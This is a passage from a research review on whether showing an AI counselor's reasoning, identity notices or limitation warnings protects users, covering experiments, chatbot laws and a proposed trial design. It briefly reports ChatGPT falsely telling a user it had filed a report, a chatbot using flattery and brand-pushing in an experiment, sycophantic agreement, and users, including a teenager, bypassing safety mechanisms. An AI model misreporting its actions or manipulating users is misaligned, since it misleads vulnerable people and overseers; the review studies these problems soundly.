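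One participant decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation." Another would rather not have known how Day worked, because he expected to keep "looking for, like, hooks." Others found the information empowering, and one thought it mattered no more than knowing how a vacuum cleaner works. Many participants realized that Day had often been following a fixed pattern when it seemed to be learning about them, but they still talked about what Day "wanted" or "decided."

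Of the long-term studies, this one comes closest to testing visible reasoning, but the researchers revealed the plan only after the month of chatting. They didn't measure dependence or test whether people would have used Day less if they had seen the plan from the start. The reactions suggest that the content of a display matters a great deal. "I want to help this person feel less alone" sounds like friendship, while "Goal: explore the roots of their guilt" makes it obvious that someone designed the conversation.

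### Could explanations teach users to manage alone?

Explaining a technique could also make users less dependent. If the chatbot explains why it asks what happened just before a quarrel, users might start asking themselves that question without opening the app. A displayed intention such as "I want to be supportive" doesn't give them a technique they can use on their own.

Self-help programs based on cognitive behavioral therapy work on this principle. They teach people to write down a distressing thought, look for evidence against it and plan activities that might lift their mood, so that they can eventually do this alone. But improvement during such a program doesn't show that the explanations helped, since the exercises might have worked just as well without them. The studies of treatment booklets and therapists' letters also don't show whether explanations help people manage without a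 therapist.

Pendse and colleagues doubt that explanations are enough. They argue that an explanation from an apparent authority can make people passive recipients of knowledge, and they want AI counselors to prompt users to interpret what they read in light of their own lives. After a quarrel, for example, a chatbot could ask what the user thinks caused it before offering its own view. They have not tested this proposal. The loan experiment also suggested that people can overestimate what they have learned from an explanation.

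Practice without the chatbot may matter more. Two weeks after the AI break in Zhao and colleagues' trial, participants who had gone two weeks without AI felt more competent and autonomous than those who had gone one day (by about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure). Neither difference was significant when the break ended. The trial didn't involve explanations or emotional support, but it suggests that people gain confidence from doing things for themselves. A chatbot that explains its technique and is always available gives users the knowledge to cope alone but little reason to practice.

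## Does telling users what the chatbot is and cannot do protect them?

A developer can tell users that a chatbot is an AI, what it can help with and where it is likely to fail, without showing any of its reasoning. A short notice like this can't hurt users the way a stray diagnosis in a reasoning trace can, and many laws now require one. But most people who confide in a chatbot already know it is an AI, so it isn't clear what the notice would change.

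### The same words under a different label

TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* describes a study for the journal *MIS Quarterly* in which people found a therapist's messages more judgmental when they thought a chatbot had written them. Ryan Raimi, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, and his colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people the same few text messages between a therapist and an imaginary client with depression. They told some participants that the therapist was human and others that it was a chatbot. Before the study, Raimi had assumed that a machine couldn't seem judgmental.

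The team got this result in each of four experiments. Feeling judged also made people less willing to use the service, confide in it and follow its recommendations. When the researchers asked why, participants said that a chatbot has no life experience to draw on. A line such as "It must be difficult to feel socially isolated" sounded hollow to them.

The advice was the same under both labels, so the AI label can't have helped people tell good advice from bad. It made them less inclined to follow any of it, which protects people only when the advice is bad. The participants were also reading about someone else's problem and, unlike people who open a chatbot for help, hadn't already decided to talk to a machine.

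Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Assigned Label*, had 187 people talk to a mental health chatbot for one session. They randomly presented it as an AI or a human, and also varied whether its advice was empathetic or rational. Neither the label nor the advice style significantly changed how much empathy people perceived, how satisfied they were or how much they felt the session had helped. People who were more accepting of AI beforehand perceived more empathy and more benefit, and the strength of the link with empathy depended on the label.

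Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove labels have no effect. They didn't check whether participants believed the label, and anyone who disbelieved a false "human" label was effectively in the AI group. If the two groups were about equal in size, the study could also easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

A third experiment suggests that a label can affect people even when they doubt it. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that 22 adults each talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. The chatbots asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. Participants wrote more to Sam, found Sam more comforting and thought Sam more capable of feeling and acting, although most suspected that both were bots.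 They rated D12 as slightly friendlier and did not trust either one significantly more than the other.

Sam had both a human name and a human label, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With only 22 people, the sizes of these differences are also uncertain. Still, if a name and an introduction can lead people to disclose more even when they suspect Sam isn't human, an "I am an AI" notice may not cancel the effect of a warm name or of a thinking pane that expresses feelings.

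### Reminders during the conversation

Some laws require chatbots to repeat the notice during a conversation, on the theory that users who remember the chatbot can't feel anything will become less attached to it. A February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argues that research doesn't support this theory, according to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

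Studies show that people in relationships with chatbots know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* makes a similar point by citing the *ELIZA effect*, first observed in 1966, in which people attribute emotions and empathy to a program even when they know it is one.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could do harm. Some users take comfort from a chatbot but are saddened that it isn't human, which other researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Reminding lonely people that the only one who seems to support them isn't human could make them feel lonelier. The two researchers fear that, at worst, a reminder could encourage a user to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed that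 wish.

Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and some parts are stronger than others. Users can know a fact and still be hurt when reminded of it, so reminders could be both useless and painful. It is less clear why a reminder would strengthen attachment. Campos-Castillo's reason is that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them, and that confiding creates closeness. But users who already know they are talking to a machine don't need a reminder to feel that it won't judge them. The final message shows that one person had the wish, but not that a reminder caused it.

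Campos-Castillo's claim also seems to contradict Raimi's finding that chatbots come across as more judgmental than people. Both could be right if people who feel judged by chatbots stop using them, leaving mostly users who feel safe. A reminder would then reach the people least likely to be put off by it.

Reminders that appear after three hours also go almost entirely to the heaviest users, who may need a break the most but may also be the most hurt by hearing that nobody is there. People in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for around five minutes a day, so they would never have seen one. Wei Bo, who talked to ChatGPT for up to 12 hours a day at his lowest points, could have seen four in a day.

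Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when to send reminders, when to pause them and how to phrase them, but they don't want to abolish them. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence. A reminder to take a break might work differently from a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, and an experiment could easily compare the two.

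### Telling people where a system fails

A notice about weaknesses gives users something they may not know. The most careful recent test used a medical image system instead of a chatbot. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI's predictions about whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. Each prediction came with the AI's score, a second score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

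Before they began, the researchers randomly gave them one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples of confident predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot even though the lesion was the same

Only the last introduction described this weakness. Ventura and colleagues preregistered the prediction that this introduction would bring trust closest to the AI's real performance, and they consider this partly confirmed. They compared participants' trust in individual predictions with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that learned about the weakness differed significantly from the group that saw no examples on three of the six measures, and on four for estimated accuracy. A general questionnaire about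 trust in the system showed no reliable effect.

Neither "better calibrated" nor "only lower" describes the change in trust well, because Ventura and colleagues call the differences in average ratings inconsistent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because the group that received it also saw examples. That group's trust in individual predictions didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw the same kinds of examples without the warning.

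Their measure of calibration also compares a person's ratings only with the AI's overall performance on the cases that person saw. If the AI is right about 70% of the time, someone who rates every prediction at 70 counts as well calibrated. But a person taking advice needs to be able to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and this measure doesn't test that.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they read beforehand. Participants judged one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Part of this difference comes from the method. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so a person who gave the same rating every time would, by luck, be closer to the AI's actual performance in some sets. In the trust ratings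 themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added nearly as much, 5.4%. Trust also didn't become better calibrated as people worked through the cases.

Another weakness of a general warning such as "I can make mistakes" is that it may lower reliance on good and bad advice equally. If it did so for the invented counselor described earlier, which gives 80 good suggestions in every 100, the warning would help only if a bad suggestion did more than four times as much harm as a good one did good.

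A specific warning could work better. "Don't stop a medication because of something I wrote" would lower reliance on the advice that can do the most harm without lowering reliance on advice about apologies. "I have heard only your side" alerts the user who snapped at their partner that the partner's account is missing. Most readers of an AI's reasoning don't notice such gaps on their own.

Admitting a weakness may also make a chatbot more persuasive. A review, *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, cites research in which a chatbot that disclosed its limitations may have gained trust and engagement. Another review, *From robots to chatbots*, describes an experiment in which people judged a chatbot favorably when it wasn't presented as an expert but gave more personal feedback than they expected. A developer who measured only satisfaction could mistake this appeal for evidence that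 the disclosure protects users.

Raimi wants chatbots to admit their lack of experience in their replies. A chatbot could say that it hasn't experienced what the user described, instead of claiming to know how they feel, and then offer a suggestion "based on others' experiences". This would avoid the false claim, though "others' experiences" could make bad advice more convincing if the user can't see whose experiences they were. Raimi calls the approach promising but says it is in its infancy.

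### Preparing someone for help

Therapists have a more developed way to explain limits, called *role induction*. A therapist or an assistant tells new clients what will happen in therapy, what the therapist will and won't do, and what the client needs to do. The therapist might explain that progress can be uneven, that they will ask questions more often than they give advice, and that the client should say so if something isn't working.

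In 1964, Hoehn-Saric, Frank and colleagues tested a preparatory interview of this kind by giving it to half of 40 psychiatric outpatients. The prepared patients attended more regularly, behaved more as their therapists hoped and improved more on some measures. Forty years later, Katz and colleagues found that people entering outpatient drug treatment were more likely to return for at least one session if their orientation included role induction.

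These results support preparing clients, but the benefit is clearest for attendance. Many clients quit psychotherapy before it can help them, so getting them to come back is useful. But a chatbot is always available, and some people already use it too often. Preparing them in the same way could make them more comfortable with a service they should use less. To judge whether a chatbot's introduction protects users, researchers would need to know whether users ignored bad advice and sought other help when they needed it.

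A review of design advice, *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, comes close to describing role induction for chatbots. It recommends that a chatbot explain its capabilities and limits, its coaching approach, who created it and how it uses people's data. It also recommends easy access to helplines and ways to guide users toward human contact, such as naming a trusted person to call in an emergency. An introduction along these lines might read:

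> I'm an AI program, not a therapist. I can help you work out what set off a quarrel and plan what to say next. I hear only your side, and I sometimes agree too easily. Please don't start or stop a medication on my advice. If you might hurt yourself, or someone is hurting you, call a crisis line or emergency services, because I may not recognize the danger. The company stores this chat, and its staff may read it. Who could you call if I'm not enough?

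This wording is invented, and no experiment has tested it. A developer would have to make sure that each line is true of the particular app and stays true. For example, a promise of confidentiality in an app for teenagers would be false if the operator had to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, as a new California law will require. Users also don't read long introductions, so the developer could show the lines about medication and danger again when those subjects come up and users have a reason to read them.

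### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly chosen identity disclosure, along with rules for crises. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states this year, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. Most require notices that the chatbot isn't human and a plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and ban the chatbot from posing as a licensed professional. The table compares the main laws in force in December 2026.

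| Law | Systems it covers | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, House Bill 452 (2025) | Mental health chatbots | It is an AI, not a human. Required before first use, after a week without use and whenever the user asks |
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | AI used to provide therapy | No general notice. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not let an AI conduct it |
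| New York, AI companion law (2025) | Companions that simulate an ongoing human relationship | The user isn't talking to a human. Required at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours |
| California, Senate Bill 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | It is an AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Known minors always get this notice, plus a reminder every three hours |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact directly with people | It is an AI, unless that is obvious. Required by the first interaction |

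None of these laws requires a chatbot to show its reasoning. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation, but only for certain decisions that organizations make about people using high-risk AI systems, such as refusing someone a loan. It doesn't cover a chatbot's suggestion to apologize to a partner. The laws don't forbid visible reasoning either, so a companion app could comply with all the notice rules and still display "That makes me sad" as its reasoning above every reply.

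Utah law comes closest to requiring a statement of limits. It gives a company a defense against some charges if, among other things, the company keeps and files a written policy describing the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations. However, users may never read that policy.

Exceptions limit the protection that disclosure laws offer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not require operators to tell adults that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would realize it anyway. Operators must tell every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, but that doesn't help an adult judge a chatbot's advice. The law also exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. JCOTS notes concerns that these exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots, even though many people use them for comfort. Illinois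 goes further by restricting AI therapy itself, but people can still ask a general assistant about a quarrel.

Senate Bill 243 does more to address crises than to help users understand what a chatbot is and cannot do. Before letting a companion chatbot engage with users, operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. They must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law was the first of its kind with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

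California will soon add to these rules. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119 on September 10. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. It limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires built-in mental health resources, safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The law can't take effect before January 2027 because its title, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains no urgency declaration.

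*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. If a company chooses the second option, its adult users will be subject to rules that lawmakers designed for children. Researchers could then compare adults' use before and after the change, if companies shared the data.

Congress had passed no chatbot law when JCOTS published its survey in August, but one bill, the GUARD Act, would require regular notices that a chatbot doesn't provide licensed services such as therapy. Such a notice is more useful than one saying the chatbot isn't human, because a user can know it's a machine and still think it has a clinician's knowledge. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company behind Character.AI over a chatbot named Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

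JCOTS recommends a permanent on-screen notice and a break reminder every two hours for all users. It also suggests that chatbots avoid personal pronouns and imitation empathy by default. This rule would directly affect visible reasoning such as "I want to help this person feel less alone," which contains both. JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence yet that particular design features cause harm across the population, but argues for acting anyway because the worst harms are so severe.

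### Psychologists and the FDA's advisers

In its 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy and called for laws to stop them from posing as licensed professionals. Besides notices, it also wants clinicians to ask about chatbot use, and its *Discussing AI use in therapy* offers guidance on how to raise the subject. In a survey by the association, which JCOTS cites, 35% of psychologists had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional, and 39% had patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves.

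A therapist who knows what the chatbot advised can correct that advice in a way that no notice can. But this protects only people who have a therapist and are willing to tell them about it.

In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with depression. Members thought such a device might improve access to care but worried about how it would respond to suicidal patients. The FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health at the time, and it doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

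The FDA's authority depends largely on what a maker intends its product to do. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression has to show the agency evidence that it is safe and effective, while a company that sells a general assistant usually doesn't, even if thousands of depressed people confide in it. Those users get at most a notice that they are talking to an AI, and have to judge the advice for themselves.

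## How should reasoning be shown, and how can a display be tested?

A developer who wants to give users more than a notice has to decide how much of the reasoning to show, when to show it and how to word it. Nobody has compared these options in emotional support, so the evidence for each comes mostly from other kinds of tasks.

### How much to show

A full trace gives users the best chance of spotting a reason that the reply leaves out. But it may contain a stray diagnosis, and few people will read several hundred words during a bad night. A summary is quicker to read but hides whatever the developer's filter removes. If the developer shows nothing, the reasoning can't hurt anyone, but users can examine only the reply.

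The best choice may depend on what the user already knows. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated how familiar they were with each problem before seeing the AI's answer. The table shows how often they correctly judged whether that answer was right.

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
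| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation or a summary, while people who didn't know it did better with more explanation, but some of these results come from very few judgments. If the pattern holds in counseling, showing the reasoning would help most on subjects the user knows little about.

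A short stated rationale is probably the best default, because it can give users something to check without passing judgment on them. Brevity alone doesn't make it safe, since one paragraph of reasoning raised agreement in the hiring experiment about as much as three did. A chatbot can also make up a reason after the fact. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a hypothetical traveler who asks an AI assistant why it recommended a destination. The answer mentions his child and his love of the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those facts shaped the recommendation or only the explanation.

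### When to show it and how to word it

Showing reasoning before the reply affects what people expect from the reply. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, some participants read a warm thinking pane and then found the advice too plain. If the reasoning comes after the reply, people can react to the advice first. Sun and colleagues found that timing made no significant difference, but their participants were checking facts.

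Showing the reasoning only on request protects people who would rather not read it, but many users would probably never ask, since most participants in Kim's experiment never clicked on a source. Showing all of it at once can confuse people, as in Mathur and Desai's story of Margaret, a 72-year-old who uses a medication app. The app flags a pattern for her to discuss with her doctor. When she asks what caused the concern, it gives her an accurate list of fatigue counts, blood pressure averages and adherence scores. The list confuses her, and she never mentions the pattern to her doctor. Mathur and Desai suggest spreading such an explanation over several turns and inviting questions. Similarly, an AI counselor could always show one sentence of reasoning and offer more if the user wants it.

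Cox and colleagues instructed their model to write "the user" in its displayed thinking, so a developer could remove that distant phrase by changing one line. "You" would sound warmer, but it could also make a judgment hurt more. A safer change is to have the display repeat what the person wrote ("you said you snapped after a long day") instead of judging them ("you have a temper").

A display can also include doubts and alternatives. Among Palod's participants, those who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. However, participants rated only 72.4% of the two-sided arguments helpful, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided ones. An AI counselor could give one reason to apologize tonight and one reason to wait, although this might not help someone who already can't stop going over a decision. The counselor could also ask about a doubtful assumption, such as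 "Have you two spoken since?" after a quarrel. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes an interface in which users correct the model's reasoning, but only at points where the model needs their feedback.

### Crises and possible delusions

Someone who mentions suicide needs a short reply that puts help first, without a pane of reasoning. The chatbot should still explain in one sentence why its reply changed, such as "This number is here because you said you want to die." Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which users felt shocked and rejected when a safety mechanism cut them off, especially if they couldn't see why. Some then wrote prompts to get around it. Pendse and colleagues also cite the case of a teenager who bypassed a chatbot's safeguards, obtained information about suicide and later killed himself.

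Showing reasoning to people with delusions requires a different kind of caution. *Characterizing the spiral* reports that people with psychotic illness tend to reach conclusions on little evidence and to see intentions behind what others do, so a stray line in a trace could easily alarm them. It is less clear whether previously healthy people who develop delusions while using a chatbot share these tendencies.

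A developer could hide the reasoning when the chatbot detects a possible delusion, but models often misjudge who is delusional. A frightened user might also take the reasoning's sudden disappearance as proof that the chatbot is hiding something. It would be safer to show everyone the same short rationale from the start and leave out the chatbot's assessments of users.

### Reflective interpretability

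Pendse and colleagues propose a broader standard, which they call *reflective interpretability*. They model it on informed consent in therapy, which they describe as a continuing conversation about what the client needs and where the limits are. It has three parts:

- Users can make sense of how the chatbot produced its replies.
- Users know the fixed limits of its support and what triggers them.
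- The design encourages users to reflect on replies and interpret them in ways that serve their long-term well-being.

The third part goes well beyond showing reasoning, because it treats the user as the authority on their own life. Pendse and colleagues suggest meeting the standard through role induction and three other practices borrowed from mental health care.

One option is *intervention titration*. A psychiatrist adjusts a drug by regularly asking the patient about its benefits and side effects. A chatbot could likewise ask which approaches help and which feel wrong, and show how a conversation might have gone under another type of therapy. This could help people like the user outside the United States who felt as if the chatbot were someone in California. But a chatbot that adjusts only to what users like could drift toward telling them what they want to hear, so it would also need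 to ask about things like sleep, or whether they have talked to their partner.

Another is the *advance directive*, in which people state while well how they want others to treat them in a crisis. Users who opt in would describe their warning signs, what helps them and whom they trust. The chatbot could later suggest calling that trusted person. A directive could also record whether the user wants to see predictions, since some young people in the workshops by Poulsen and colleagues feared seeing them. The drawback is that the directive would contain sensitive details about users and their friends.

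Finally, better explanations can't replace a person who reads complaints. Pendse and colleagues want a dedicated team to investigate complaints and tell users what went wrong. They describe a man who felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world and tried to report this to OpenAI. ChatGPT gave him the false impression that it had filed a report for him, and the company's support staff sent standard replies.

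Pendse and colleagues have not tested these proposals. Besides warning about raw traces, they acknowledge that extra steps may drive away users, many of whom turn to chatbots because they can start talking at once. People from different cultures may also interpret the same information differently. To check for such problems, they suggest measuring whether a new feature increases users' sense of agency (with the State Hope Scale) without making them less willing to use the service (with the Program Feedback Scale).

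### Getting people to think first

*Cognitive forcing functions* are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either decide for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

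When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People with one of the three forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of those cases. The three designs did not differ significantly, so making people wait may work about as well as asking for their own view.

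When the AI was wrong, people did better with the designs they liked and trusted less. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. This difference appeared on the complete task, which required finding the ingredient and choosing a replacement, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

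Other results are more discouraging:

- **Questions about a plan.** Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People asked what a plan took for granted missed fewer errors than people asked what would happen if a step changed. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, and asking both kinds didn't help. A second analysis in the paper reverses the order of the groups, and also which tasks were harder, so someone may have reversed the coding.
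- **Partial explanations.** In two experiments with 474 people in total, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that leaving gaps for people to fill reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but less than a full explanation did.
- **Psychiatric decisions.** Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about patients' risk of violence.
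- **Too many prompts.** *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made people defer to the AI more, and notes that frequent alerts can wear physicians out.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested warnings. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or pushing a brand. When separate software detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and asked the person to reconsider. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With warnings they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%. When they had to type a response before continuing, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly lower than without warnings.

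People seldom recognized the manipulation even when the warnings changed what they did, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. The detector raised false alarms, so the warnings may have made people less likely to follow good advice too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not test for this, since they measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations.

Asking users for their own views first gives them more work. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people try six obstacles in a writing task, including one that made them draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. All six increased workload and time, although people felt the result was more their own. In counseling, a developer should never put such a step between a user and a crisis line.

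A person's first opinion can also bias how they judge the advice. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. Someone who has just typed "my partner provoked me" may likewise welcome advice that agrees, and a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to give it after reading those words. One untested remedy is for the software to withhold the user's opinion from the model until the model has written its advice.

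### Rewriting a trace about guilt

A model might write this invented trace about Cox's participant who felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents:

> "User feels guilty about not seeing parents. People-pleaser? Sounds enmeshed with family. Wants to hear it's fine. Don't know how often they visit or how the parents treat them. Weekly call is the standard suggestion. Keep it warm."

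A developer could show this rationale instead:

> "A short weekly call is common advice for this kind of guilt, because a set time may be easier to keep than a promise to visit more. It assumes that your parents want more contact and that talking to them usually does you good, but you haven't mentioned either. If the guilt comes from things they say to you, calling more could make it worse. Does a call fit your situation?"

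| In the trace | In the rationale | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "User feels guilty" | Speaks to "you" | The third person sounds as if the system were discussing someone who isn't there. |
| "People-pleaser? Sounds enmeshed" | Removed | One message can't support either label. |
| "Wants to hear it's fine" | Removed | It is a guess about motives, and the person could take it as an accusation. |
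| "Don't know how often they visit or how the parents treat them" | Two assumptions and a warning | The person can correct these, and they show when the advice would be wrong. |
| "Standard suggestion" | "Common advice" | It keeps the person from thinking that the chatbot worked out the idea specially for them. |
| "Keep it warm" | Removed | It gives no reason for the advice. |
| Nothing | A closing question | It invites the person to disagree. |

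These changes make the rationale easier to question but can also make it less faithful. If the guess about a people-pleaser influenced the advice, deleting it hides a real reason. In that case, the system should write new advice without the guess or ask about the family directly. The point about a set time gives the user a testable reason to make the call, but it wasn't in the trace, so the developer shouldn't present it as how the AI reached its answer.

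### A trial that could settle the matter

A convincing trial would randomly assign people with real symptoms of depression or anxiety to one of four versions of the same AI counselor. One version would show only the replies, and each of the other three would add either a reasoning trace, a short rationale or a displayed intention. In all four versions, the model would write its reasoning before the reply, and the software would show or hide the text. The rationale would need its own box, because putting it inside the reply would change the reply.

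Even so, the conversations would soon diverge as people reacted to what they saw, so researchers could insert fixed exercises in which everyone with the same problem gets exactly the same suggestion. All four versions should also take the same time to respond, unlike those in Cox's experiment, because a wait can change how people judge advice.

Some of the fixed suggestions should be deliberately weak but safe. For example, the chatbot could suggest writing a letter to a partner even though the user has said the partner finds letters cold, or tidying a drawer before a difficult call. Clinicians would check in advance that each weak suggestion had a clearly better alternative and would at worst waste a little time. Each person would get both good and weak suggestions, so researchers could see whether a display helps people tell them apart.

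The trial should last at least four weeks, with weak suggestions near the beginning and the end, and a follow-up a few months later. Researchers would measure:

- **Acceptance:** whether people chose each suggestion and, a few days later, whether they had acted on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that chat records mostly don't reveal what users go on to decide.
- **Distress:** mood before and after each session, and whether anything in the display upset them.
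- **Dependence:** a questionnaire, time spent with other people, and how they cope during a few days without the app.
- **Outcome:** symptoms rated by interviewers who don't know which version each person used.

Asking people how much they trust a chatbot can't replace these measures. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that showed the evidence for a chatbot's claims made people trust the chatbot less, but they relied on it just as much.

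### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 40% of people accept a piece of weak advice when they see only the reply, and 50% accept it when they also see a display. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no answers vary in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference.

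The two experiments with supportive chatbots had 77 to 94 people per group. Experiments of that size would detect this ten-point rise only about a quarter of the time, and would reliably detect only rises of 20 points or more.

Comparing three displays with the replies alone takes three tests, which raises the risk of a false positive. A standard correction divides the 5% significance level by three, which increases the number of people needed to 513 per group, or 2,052 across the four groups. Kirk and colleagues recruited almost that many for their month-long trial. Showing each person several weak suggestions would reduce the number needed. With four suggestions and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers, a single comparison would need about 183 people per group instead of 385.

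Dropout, by contrast, increases the number of people needed at the start. If 35% left before the follow-up, as in the trial of Kai, researchers would have to start with 593 per group to finish with 385. Symptoms and dependence would need separate sample-size calculations, since a display's effect on them could be much smaller.

A trial of this size could still miss rare harms. If none of 385 people came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/385, or 0.8%. Developers would have to keep looking for rarer harms after release.

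### Consent, monitoring and stopping

Researchers can't reveal in advance which suggestions are weak without spoiling the test. They can tell participants that some suggestions will be less useful than others, that clinicians have checked every suggestion for safety, and that the chatbot may display text about them that they find unpleasant. These warnings may make participants more watchful than ordinary users, but would do so in every group. Researchers should tell participants which suggestions were weak as soon as their part ends, and let them withdraw their data. Participants' ability to weigh risks can change with their condition, so researchers should ask for consent again during the trial.

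The first trial should exclude people who are in immediate danger or currently psychotic, even though they may be most at risk from a display. It also shouldn't show raw traces. Software could remove diagnoses and predictions about the user, and clinicians could review a sample. The trial would then test a milder trace than the one DeepSeek users see, and the researchers would have to say so in their results.

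Trained staff would need to be available whenever the chatbot is. In the Therabot trial, there were 15 safety interventions among 106 users. At that rate, staff would have to step in roughly 300 times among 2,052 people. If someone mentioned suicide, the software would turn off the display and the weak suggestions, show the same crisis message in every group and alert a clinician.

The researchers should set the stopping rules before they start. A participant would stop using the experimental chatbot and get a call from a clinician if their symptoms worsened by a fixed amount or they showed signs of a delusion. An independent board would see the results for each group and could end one version without stopping the others. The board should pause a version after any serious injury or suicide attempt that the display might have contributed to.

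The board also needs a rule for smaller differences, because frequent checks produce false alarms. Five evenly spaced looks at the data, each at the 5% level, would show a significant difference about 14% of the time even if none existed. Researchers therefore usually require stronger evidence of benefit at early looks. For harm, the board could reasonably act on weaker evidence, since wrongly removing a thinking pane hurts users much less than leaving a harmful one in place.
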